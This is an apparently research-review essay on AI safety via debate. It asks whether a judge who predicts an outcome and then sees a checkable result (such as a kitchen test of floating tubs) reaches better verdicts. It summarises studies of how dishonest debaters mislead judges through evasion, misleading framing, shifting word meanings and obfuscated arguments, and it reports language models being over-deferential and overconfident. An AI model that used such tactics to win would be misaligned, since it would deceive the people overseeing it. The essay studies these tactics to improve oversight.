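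Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, looked for the cause in the brain. Thirty people watched twelve discs appear one after another at different positions. After the sixth disc, they said whether the centre of the distribution the discs came from lay to the left or right of a line, and at the end they estimated where the centre was. Discs that appeared after the choice influenced the final estimate more if they agreed with it than if they contradicted it. The effect was weaker when people didn't choose a side and a computer cue, which was right 75% of the time, told them the side.

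Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields showed no sign that the parietal cortex, which handles spatial information, registered the contradictory discs less precisely. People took in the evidence but used less of it. Park and colleagues see this as good news, because people could learn to use information that the brain has kept.

The conditions in these experiments were very different from a classroom's. No single disc settled the question, and in Park and colleagues' experiment only the first two discs after the choice showed the effect. Each disc and the gap after it together lasted 0.15 seconds, so the bias covered about a third of a second of evidence. The results suggest that someone who has chosen a side will underrate weak or noisy evidence against it, especially if it comes soon afterwards, but they don't show that a student who predicts wrongly will fail to see a pin fall.

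### Do language models stand by their answers?

In many experiments on AI debate the judge is a language model, so it matters whether models have the same tendency. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They asked it questions such as whether a city's latitude was 16.8 or 25.3. After it answered, a second prompt offered advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. Gemma then gave a final answer.

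The second prompt showed Gemma's first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Researchers can't hide a person's first answer this way, because people remember what they said. A model like Gemma works only from the text in its prompt, so hiding the answer removes the commitment and leaves everything else unchanged.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed its answer, it switched 85.0% of the time with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When Gemma saw its own answer and blank advice, it never switched, and seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points although it had received no new information. This bias toward a visible answer disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the answer came from another model. It then switched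 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer without rereading the question. They asked which of two numbers was even, and in some trials replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answer. So a visible answer influences Gemma less when the question is easy to check, though Gemma still kept an obvious mistake about a quarter of the time.

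The same model was also too easy to sway. Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal observer who follows Bayes' rule. If she is confident in her answer with probability *p*, and an adviser with accuracy *a* gives the opposite answer, her confidence should fall to

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

With *p* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.7, this is 0.27/0.34, or 79%, so she should keep her answer. In this situation, Gemma switched more than half the time when it couldn't see its own answer, and became likely to stay only once its confidence passed 96%. Advice that is right half the time is useless on a question with two options, yet it still swayed Gemma more often than not when Gemma's confidence was below 77%. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. Kumaran and colleagues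 suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also preferred their own visible answers. Models have improved a great deal since then, but later work has found related problems. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models in up to five scenarios and found that they may favour their earlier choices when judging options. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concludes that a model's reported confidence depends more on whether it has committed to an answer than on whether the answer is right. If so, asking a model judge how sure it is after a prediction would mostly measure its commitment to that prediction.

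Debaters have a similar problem. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models hold 60 three-round policy debates and privately rate their chances of winning after each round. Only one side can win, so when both are very confident, at least one is overconfident. A judge should give little weight to a debater's confidence.

### Which effect wins?

When there are two options, the formula implies that the ideal observer should switch exactly when *a*, the reliability of the source that contradicts her, is greater than *p*, her confidence. This helps explain why commitment sometimes matters a lot and sometimes hardly at all.

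Suppose a judge is 60% sure that the putty ball wins. A source that disagrees and is right 70% of the time should change her mind. If stating her answer raises her confidence to 81%, as a visible answer would have done for Gemma, the same source will not change it. A source that is right 99% of the time would persuade her in both cases. Commitment therefore does harm when the evidence is strong enough to change an open mind but too weak to change one that has taken a position.

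Most of the experiments fit this pattern. The children in Theobald and Brod's study of heavy spheres gave up their misconception even after committing to it, probably because a computer told them the answer each time and they had no reason to doubt it. People who confidently misname a capital city also readily accept the correction, since they take it to be true. By contrast, Deutsch and Gerard's students resisted the opinions of strangers, and Gemma resisted advice of limited accuracy.

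Peer instruction falls in between, because the contradiction comes from a neighbour who may be wrong. An early vote might help some students notice their mistake but lead others to defend it, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. That would fit the small study by Lasry, Charles and Whittaker, in which classes with and without a first vote did about equally well.

A person's certainty about a result matters less if she doubts that the result bears on her belief. A student may be certain that the rubber ball knocked over the pin but say that the instructor threw it harder. For her, the result is only weak evidence about momentum. The physics student who blames friction and the child who thinks the ball was odd are reasoning the same way. A prediction rules out these explanations only if the person has already agreed that the test is fair and that her belief implies the outcome she wrote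 down.

It may also matter what the person commits to. A judge who says "the dishonest debater is right" has taken a side, and changing her verdict means admitting that she chose badly. A judge who says "if that account is right, the putty ball will knock over the pin" has only said what follows from someone else's claim. Gemma did not favor an answer presented as another model's, and the bias in Park and colleagues' experiment was weaker after a computer cue. Both results suggest that a judge would resist correction less after the second kind of commitment, though none of these researchers compared the two directly.

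## How have debates on questions with surprising answers gone so far?

### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In one of the earliest tests of debate between people, in 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI had people argue over puzzles from Lewis Epstein's book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The puzzles need little mathematics but confuse most people, and a physics teacher might choose similar questions for a demonstration.

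One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time within ten minutes of reading. They reasoned that a layperson who pays a physicist based on how good the answers look will get lazy and wrong answers. They also thought that rules that keep a human expert honest might work for training AI.

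At first the debaters exchanged free-form messages of up to 350 characters, and workers hired online judged the transcripts. These workers tended to rush, so the team switched to able, motivated judges who could question the debaters. The debates were still unreliable, even when judges spent about an hour on one. The team had also planned to compare verdicts with the answers judges gave before reading any arguments, but dropped this partly because the 90% target was quicker to check. As a result, the experiments don't show how many judges began with the wrong answer or changed their minds.

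Dishonest debaters could evade the honest debater's pointed questions by pretending not to understand them, calling them ambiguous, or replying with questions of their own, and judges lost track of which objections were still unanswered. They could also set up the problem in a misleading way and then make only true claims. In a debate about the bowling pin, for example, a dishonest debater might open by asking which ball loses more of its motion. He could then say truthfully that the putty ball stops and the rubber ball doesn't, and the honest debater would have to use her turns to attack his framework instead of explaining her own.

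To prevent this, the team introduced recursion, which narrows the dispute each round, as in the example of counting the primes below a billion. Both debaters simultaneously state an answer and its supporting claims, then object to each other's claims, and the next round covers only one disputed claim. The judge may assume that at least one debater is honest, and so can accept anything they agree on.

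Recursion made ambiguous words more useful to the dishonest debater. For example, he might say that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. (The only primes in that range are 2, 3, 5 and 7.) He lists 2, 3 and 5 if the honest debater challenges the first half, or 5 and 7 if she challenges the second. Each half looks right when the judge sees it alone, but he has counted 5 twice by changing what "between" means.

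The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate and shows the judge the answer. The copy has no information about which half of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the second half is false. If it says that both ranges include 5, the two halves don't add up to the total. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are too long for the judge to read.

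Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team had its debaters imitate the process in good faith. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters went back to the earlier round, the other debater settled on an answer, and they replayed the debate from there.

All these rules make the debaters commit to their claims, but none of them asks the judge to say what she expects.

### The slinky question

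Barnes and her colleagues tried a question about the counterintuitive behaviour of slinkies (toy coiled springs), then dropped it. Videos showed definitively what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation for it. The team neither expected nor required debate to work when a debater can only say that the evidence shows something happens.

This was reasonable, because they wanted questions whose arguments they could follow in enough detail to see which claims were wrong and why a judge had missed the mistake. Their kind of debate also needs an argument that the debaters can divide into smaller claims, and a video has no intermediate steps to dispute. Barnes and Christiano later distinguished knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning, which they thought debate was suited to, from knowledge gained by generalising from data.

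A method that shows the judge results could use the question the OpenAI team rejected. The judge writes down what she expects the spring to do, watches the video, and sees that she was wrong. She can reach the right verdict without the explanation, just as many Harvard students could give the outcome of a demonstration but not explain it. The unreliable debates at OpenAI are therefore weak evidence against showing a judge the result, because the team excluded the kind of question that a result could settle without an argument.

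A debater might also be able to use a result to defend something she knows but can't justify. For example, an AI system might have learned from thousands of measurements that a certain alloy cracks in the cold, without being able to say why. It could lose a debate based on argument alone, but it could still make a prediction for someone to test.

However, the lack of an explanation would cause problems. The dishonest debater could say that the spring in the video was unusual, or that the question is about a slightly different case. Without knowing why the spring behaves as it does, the honest debater would have trouble showing that the difference doesn't matter. The judge would be like the child who decides that something is odd about one particular ball. The judge would also need some assurance that the video was genuine.

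### Arguments too complicated to refute

After adding recursion and cross-examination, Barnes and Christiano found a problem they could not fix, which they called **obfuscated arguments**. A dishonest debater can make an argument so large that both debaters know it contains a mistake but neither can find it.

Their simplest illustration uses a 617-digit number known as RSA-2048. A fast test proves it is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If she could always tell, she could find a factor by repeatedly splitting the range of possible factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one. So she has to choose at random which claim to attack. If ten rounds of splitting each claim in two lead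 to 1,024 small claims and only one is false, she has about one chance in a thousand of reaching it.

The judge can't distrust every argument said to have a flaw that nobody can locate, because a dishonest debater can make the same claim about a long argument that is correct. Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, since the two arguments look so different. But they believed people could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, and that these would be hard to tell apart from honest ones.

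*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a theoretical remedy, in which the second debater estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one.

A result could also avoid the problem, because it can refute a conclusion without anyone finding the flaw in the argument. In one OpenAI debate, the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong, since it would have allowed perpetual motion, but couldn't say where the argument failed. Running water through the two pipes would have shown which side was right.

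### Quotations from a story the judge can't read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave judges evidence they could rely on. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story that the judge had not, and they argued over two possible answers to a difficult question about it. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations from the story. Software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew that the words were in the story but not what came before or after them.

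Judges could ask questions in every round and decided when to stop. Before the debate and after each round, they gave the probability that each answer was right. Their final score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who was 90% sure of the correct answer after continuing twice scored −0.25. One who was 90% sure of the wrong answer scored −3.42, so it didn't pay to exaggerate one's confidence.

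For comparison, other judges talked to a single consultant, who argued for the correct answer half of the time. Researchers call this arrangement **consultancy**.

| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% correct | 74% correct |
| GPT-4 | 78% correct | 80% correct |

Only the difference between debate and consultancy with human debaters was significant (p = 0.04). Human debates also took fewer rounds than human consultancies, 2.7 compared with 4.0, and revealed only about 3.5% of the story. GPT-4 quoted less than human debaters and often repeated the same quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. With GPT-4 as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one.

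This is good evidence that a judge who can verify small pieces of a text can reach the right answer without reading all of it. But the judges rarely had an opinion to overcome, since in 91% of cases they put the chances between 45% and 55% before the debate. Writing down a probability is a kind of commitment, but a judge who starts at 50% hasn't made a prediction that can fail. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test judges with strong existing views.

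False intuitions still caused some mistakes. Human debates led to about 24 wrong verdicts, and in 29% of them, or about seven, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition of the judge's. (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines deliberate rhetorical tricks.) In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before anyone could expose a lie.

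### Judges who begin with the wrong answer

Two later experiments recorded what judges believed before the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each judge recorded an answer and a confidence rating, questioned one or two GPT-4o advisers over three rounds, and answered again.

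Carro and colleagues ran the other experiment, on specialised scientific and technological topics. Their team's earlier paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), used a model as the judge and lists measuring judges' prior beliefs as a promising next step. In the new study, people first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific claims, rated their confidence, read one debate and chose again.

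| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, true general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, false general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, sceptics were almost as accurate as everyone else before the debate, so their general views did little to make them wrong on these claims. Comparing judges by confidence is more useful. Among judges whose first answer was wrong, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. Trivia experiments find the opposite pattern, called hypercorrection. The results probably differ because a judge in a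 debate hears the correction from someone who may be lying.

Rahman and colleagues found that having an opponent made judges harder to mislead but also harder to correct. When judges started out wrong, 74.7% switched to the right answer after a single consultant argued for it, while the study's figures imply that only about 45% did so after a debate. When judges started out right, about half switched to the wrong answer after a consultant argued for it, compared with about 15% after a debate.

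Carro and colleagues came closer to testing questions on which judges start out wrong. Of the 45 judges with a false general belief who read a debate, only nine chose the correct specific claim beforehand and 20 chose it afterwards, with 13 switching from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. An exact test on those 15 changes gives p ≈ 0.007, but the value is 0.163 after Carro and colleagues' correction for their many comparisons. The improvement is probably real, but 23 of the 36 judges who began with the wrong answer kept it, and the group still did worse than chance.

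Combining judges' votes didn't solve this. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate. When most of the group held the false general belief, the majority vote was right 19.4% of the time before the debate and 41.7% afterwards, about the same as individual judges.

The false beliefs in this experiment were also probably easier to correct than a typical physics misconception. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics, on which people hold weaker opinions. A judge who thinks that supersonic passenger flight never worked only needs to learn about Concorde, which one debater describes. The other debater replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A quick search would have shown who was right, but the instructions forbade participants to look anything up. The experiment therefore measures how well argument works when judges can't check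 the answer. On these questions, argument corrected about one wrong judge in three.

### When the judge is a model

Carro and colleagues also gave language models a false general belief in their instructions. With this belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are difficult to interpret because the instructions asked the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the arguments were good enough. A model that kept the false belief may just have been staying in character.

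Other experiments test whether a model judge can use evidence it can check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The same model also acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairs of strong and weak models. In three pairs, the judge's macro-F1 score, which counts correct and incorrect solutions equally, was 7 to 16 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Debate made no difference in the other two.

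Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. A critic who thinks a program is faulty needs very little space to name an input on which it gives the wrong output, and the judge can check the claim by working through the program with that input.

But the judge has to do the checking. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken. They summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of verifying it. In those pairs the critic was also no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, so Elasky and colleagues could not separate the two causes. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

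They found that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement and that later rebuttals added nothing measurable. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which adds a mathematics task, they report that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability. Irving and Askell had suggested such a threshold in 2019, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

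Weaker judges may do better when the models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. Weak judges may find it easier to follow an agreed chain of steps than to choose between two clever opponents, though a debater determined to win has little reason to cooperate.

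Training models by debate has also been difficult. Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained by debate reached 74.7% accuracy on new mathematics problems, compared with 72.6% when trained without a critic and 77.3% when trained with an answer key. In a separate experiment, they rewarded critics for using the correct answers to persuade the judge. The critics learned to do this only slowly, and Kenton and colleagues think the judge may have been too noisy and too hard to persuade.

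## Could a debater elicit a prediction and show a checkable result within one debate?

Judges in debate experiments have weighed arguments, read quotations from a hidden story and worked through programs on a critic's test case. No published experiment seems to have asked them to predict a test's outcome and then shown them the result. A debater could do this in a few turns if the dispute depends on a step that a quick test can settle. The ice cube puzzle from OpenAI's 2019 debates has such a step.

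### The ice cube with a bubble

An ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in a bowl of water. When it melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? Suppose the ice weighs 90 grams and the bubble has a volume of 30 cubic centimetres. Ice is less dense than water, so 90 grams of ice takes up about 98 cubic centimetres, or 128 with the bubble. By Archimedes' principle, a floating object displaces (pushes aside) its own weight of water. Ninety grams of water fills 90 cubic centimetres, so 90 of the cube's 128 cubic centimetres lie below the surface. When the ice melts, it becomes 90 grams of water and fills exactly the space that the cube took up below the surface. The air from the bubble escapes into the room, and the water level stays the same.

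A dishonest debater would probably argue that the level falls. He might say that the bubble takes up room under the water, and that the water fills the gap when the air escapes. This argument leaves out the ice above the surface. A solid 90-gram cube would have only 8 cubic centimetres above the surface. The bubble makes the cube float higher, with 30 more cubic centimetres above the surface, which exactly offsets the room the bubble takes.

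A judge can check most of the honest debater's case just by reading it:

| Step in the argument | How the judge can check it in text |
|---|---|
| 90 g of ice melts into 90 g of water | Common sense, since no water enters or leaves the bowl |
| 90 g of water fills 90 cubic cm | By looking it up, or remembering that a litre weighs a kilogram |
| A floating 90 g cube displaces 90 cubic cm, however much air it contains | Only by following a further argument |
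| 90 − 90 = 0, so the level does not change | Arithmetic |

A judge who likes the bubble argument will doubt the third step. The honest debater could ask her to imagine replacing the submerged part of the cube with water. That water would stay where it was, so the water around it must push up with a force equal to that water's weight. The push is the same whatever fills the space, so the cube it holds up must weigh the same as the water that would fill the space. This is a good argument, but the judge can't check it the way she checks a subtraction. The opponent could also confuse her, because "the water displaced by the ice cube" could refer to the whole cube or to the ice without its bubble.

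The judge could run a test in her kitchen instead of relying on the argument. She takes two plastic tubs with lids, one clearly larger than the other, and adds coins until each weighs 90 grams. She then floats them one at a time in a large measuring jug containing 500 millilitres of water. If extra air makes a floating object displace more water, the larger tub should raise the level further. If only weight matters, both tubs will raise it to about 590 millilitres. This takes a few minutes, while a large ice cube might take an hour to melt.

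### A possible exchange, step by step

With that test, the debate could go like this:

1. **The honest debater poses a question with definite outcomes.** "Two tubs weigh the same, but one is bigger and holds more air. Which will raise the water further, the big one, the small one or neither?"
2. **The judge records an answer and a confidence.** She might write "the big one, 80%". She answers a question about the tubs and doesn't say which debater is right, since people may defend a verdict more stubbornly than a prediction.
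3. **Both debaters say beforehand what each outcome would imply.** The honest debater writes that if the levels match, air inside a floating object adds nothing to the water it displaces, and that if the big tub wins, her own argument fails. The opponent has to accept this or explain now why the tubs are a bad comparison. Each writes without seeing the other's statement. The judge then notes how likely each outcome would be if the honest debater were right, and how likely if she were wrong.
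4. **The judge sees the result and checks it.** She reads the jug herself and writes down both levels before either debater comments.
5. **The honest debater links the result to the disputed claim.** She explains that the bubble is to the ice cube what the extra air is to the big tub, and goes through the subtraction. The opponent replies, and the judge gives her verdict and a new confidence.

People can handle the second step. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the debate. They were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% when their confidence after the debate was at least 75. Confidence before the debate was less informative. Judges who began with low confidence improved by about four percentage points more than the others, but the difference was not significant.

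The third step is stricter than usual debate rules. Michael and colleagues, for example, told their AI debaters they could revise their arguments and claims as the debate went on. That is reasonable when new evidence arrives every round, but it would defeat the purpose here, because a debater could avoid ever losing a test by deciding what it means after seeing the result.

The fifth step is easy to underestimate. After some debates, Carro and colleagues asked judges about a related claim on the same topic instead of the claim debated. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as judges who answered the original question, but with only about 89 judges the figure was not significantly better than guessing. A judge may accept that the two tubs behave alike and still not apply this to the ice cube.

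### What theory and nearby experiments cover

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) offers the closest formal model. In it, two debaters choose answers and argue, and the judge then runs a single experiment and uses its result to decide their rewards. The judge learns from an experiment *e* only that the actual world *w* belongs to a set *e*(*w*) of possible worlds, such as all those in which the two tubs raise the water equally.

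They study a simple version in which a world is a long list of features and each argument reveals the value of one. The judge can verify any feature, but only one per debate. One check is enough to prevent lies, because the opponent can point out a false claim for the judge to test and penalise. If the answer depends on at most *N* features and each debater has *N* turns, the best strategy for both is to give the true answer, since either could reveal every relevant feature alone. With fewer turns, the debate can end in a very wrong answer.

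This explains why even one checkable result could constrain a debater, but it can't show whether a prediction helps, because Kovařík and Carey assume a judge who updates her beliefs perfectly. Such a judge has no misconceptions of the kind that matter to a physics teacher.

Experiments have tried recorded probabilities and genuine quotations, but it is not known whether these would work together with a prediction. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives reason for caution. In its two studies of people judging answers with an AI model's help, the interventions meant to help gave no overall advantage. It adds that no published protocol had yet beaten letting people consult a modern frontier model in the ordinary way. An experiment on predictions should therefore compare them with ordinary consultation as well as with a debate without predictions.

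### How far must the judge trust someone?

Debate works only if whatever the debaters reveal "cannot be a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. In their example, two debaters can argue indefinitely about whether a coin came up heads, but the judge learns nothing unless someone shows her the coin.

Some results come closer to this ideal than others. The table starts with the kind that requires least trust.

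| Kind of result | What the judge does | Whom or what she still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Works it out | Her own working, or a calculator |
| An experiment at home | Follows instructions and looks | Her equipment, and that the test is a fair one |
| A program run | Runs it on a chosen input | The computer, and that the program does what the debater says |
| A quotation | Compares it with the source | The source, and that the missing context doesn't change the meaning |
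| A published figure | Looks it up | Whoever collected the data |
| A film | Watches | Whoever made it, and whoever chose it |

Arithmetic is the safest kind of result to show, but few disputes can be settled by a sum. The prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues describe takes a great deal of planning to end in a sum and a test of one number. If the judge does an experiment at home, the debaters don't produce the result, though one of them still wrote the instructions. A program is nearly as good if the judge runs it herself. If she can't read code, she can still check that a given input produces a given output, but not that the program is the one under discussion.

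The judge needs some way to confirm that quotations are genuine. Michael and colleagues used software for this. Rahman and colleagues had their AI debaters mark each piece of verified evidence and attach the address of its source. Debaters lost points for unverified evidence and for citing the same item every round. Their instructions also told them that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty", so these checks were needed.

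A film counts as a checkable result, in the strict sense, only if someone other than the debaters vouches for it. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* reports that a little contrary evidence on a screen can lead people to set aside basic expectations about how objects behave. Adults were more likely than children to accept the evidence rather than explain it away. A judge might therefore believe a faked film too readily, or decide that things on a screen follow their own rules and learn nothing about real ice.

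### The arithmetic of belief

Suppose the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the honest debater is right about the ice cube. She then floats the tubs, and both raise the water to the same mark. She had noted that this outcome had a probability of 0.95 if the honest debater was right, allowing for a misread jug, and 0.10 if she was wrong. By Bayes' rule, her belief should become

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 0.19 / 0.27 ≈ 70%.

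The calculation is easier to follow in odds, where a belief of 20% is 1 to 4. The **likelihood ratio** is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, here 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 9.5 to 4, or about 70%.

A weaker test would change the judge's belief much less. Suppose the honest debater had instead asked her to melt an ordinary ice cube in a full glass, which leaves the level unchanged. The opponent could agree that this happens with solid ice but insist that ice with a bubble behaves differently. If the judge finds this fairly plausible, she might give the result a probability of 0.95 if the honest debater is right and 0.63 if the opponent is right. The ratio is then about 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 4, and her belief that the honest debater is right rises only to 27%.

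Doubt about the source has a similar effect. Suppose the judge only sees a film of the tubs and thinks there is a 20% chance that the debater faked it. A faked film would show matching levels whether or not she is right. The probability of seeing matching levels is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.96 if the honest debater is right, and 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.28 if she is wrong. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 9.5 to 3.4.

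| What the judge sees | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A tub's lid comes off, which is equally unlikely either way | 1 | 20% |
| Ordinary ice melts without changing the level | 1.5 | 27% |
| A film of the tubs that has a 20% chance of being fake | 3.4 | 46% |
| The tubs in her own kitchen | 9.5 | 70% |
| A result strong enough to make her 90% sure | 36 | 90% |

The lid coming off would surprise the judge more than any other result in the table, but it should not change her mind about the ice cube. The verdict should depend on a result's relevance, meaning how much better one account predicts it than the other does, and surprise is a poor guide to that. A good test must also be able to count against the debater who proposes it. If the big tub had raised the water further, the judge's belief that the honest debater was right should have dropped from 20% to about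 1%, since that result has a probability of 0.05 if the honest debater is right and 0.90 if she is wrong.

Even one good test may not be enough. A judge who begins at 20% needs a ratio above 4 to change her verdict, and one who begins at 5% needs a ratio above 19. The tubs test would raise the second judge's probability only to 33%, so she would also need another independent test or the explanation that comes with the link in the fifth step.

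The formula doesn't include the judge's stated prediction. An ideal reasoner already knows how likely each outcome is under each account, so she would reach 70% whether or not she wrote down a prediction.

### Why a real judge might still gain from predicting

A real judge has to estimate the 0.10 herself, and she may do so after seeing the result. Once the tubs have matched, the opponent can say that his account never implied a different result, since sealed tubs are different from melting ice. If the judge now thinks the result had a probability of 0.6 under his account, the ratio drops from 9.5 to 1.6, and her belief reaches only 28%. The test is then as weak as the one with ordinary ice, although she has seen the same tubs.

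This is the hindsight bias that Brod and colleagues found in school pupils. A judge is less prone to it if she has written down her estimate next to the opponent's statement of what his account implies. To reduce this bias, the most useful thing to record is probably how likely each outcome is under each account, more so than the judge's own guess.

Making a prediction might also lead the judge to watch more carefully. Physics students who had predicted a demonstration's outcome were more likely to report it correctly. But committing to an answer can also make a person respond less to later evidence. If that commitment cut the weight of the tub result to 60% (on the logarithmic scale, where evidence adds up), the ratio of 9.5 would act like 3.9 and leave the judge at 49%. Whether predicting helps overall depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured both in the same debate.

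Asking lay people for probabilities at each stage is at least realistic. In *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, mock jurors estimated whether a case involved abuse or a medical disorder as evidence arrived. Their average estimate of the chance of a disorder began at 27%, was 28% after evidence about bruises, fell to 16% after the first expert's report, and rose to 94.5% after the results of a blood test. For an ideal reasoner, that last increase would require a likelihood ratio of about 92. The jurors clearly treated the blood test as far more decisive than the other evidence, but the averages don't show whether each juror gave it the right weight.

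### Adults who estimate a figure before seeing it

The best single-session evidence on adults comes from experiments in which people guess a number and then see the real one. Michael Ranney, Edward Munnich and their colleagues have run such experiments for years, mostly with figures relevant to public policy. In an early one, the typical participant guessed that legal immigrants arriving in the United States each year amounted to 10% of the population, and preferred that rate. After learning that the real figure was 0.3%, the typical participant wanted 1%, about three times the actual rate.

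Munnich, Ranney and colleagues (2003), in *Policy Shift Through Numerically-Driven Inferencing*, used the same method with 130 undergraduates at Berkeley. Students estimated a figure, said what they would prefer it to be, saw the true value with its source, and gave their preference again. A change in the preferred number isn't necessarily a change of mind, because someone who wants to halve a rate will name a different number once he knows the rate. The researchers therefore calculated each student's policy as the preferred number divided by the number the student believed to be true, and measured the shift as

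(final policy − initial policy) / initial policy.

Someone who wants to halve the rate both before and after learning the true figure has a shift of zero. Students' policies shifted significantly on three of the four questions. The exception was one of two questions about abortion, both of which had a median estimate of 10,000. When the researchers asked about abortions per million live births, the true figure was 335,000, and students who didn't want the rate to be zero shifted their policies by a median of 64%. When they asked about abortions per million women of childbearing age, the true figure was 20,000, and there was no overall shift.

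Of the 31 students who at first wanted no executions or no murders at all, 25 still did after seeing the figure. This need not be stubbornness, since a person who thinks the right number is zero has little reason to care what the current number is. For that person, the result has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Every student in this experiment estimated first, so it can't show that estimating made any difference. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) compared people who estimated first with people who didn't. About 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change, but American adults put the figure much lower. In a first experiment with 1,116 people, those who saw an unrelated advertisement estimated 63% on average. Those told that "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists agreed gave about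 the same estimate, 62%, while those given the figure 97.5% estimated 78%. The number worked much better than the vague phrase, though many people still didn't fully adopt it.

In the second experiment, some participants estimated the level of agreement before they read the statement. Their later estimates were about 7 points higher than those of people who only read it, and they were about 10 points more confident. Liberals and conservatives responded about equally. But the final question asked for the figure participants had just read, so those who estimated first might have remembered it better without being more convinced by it.

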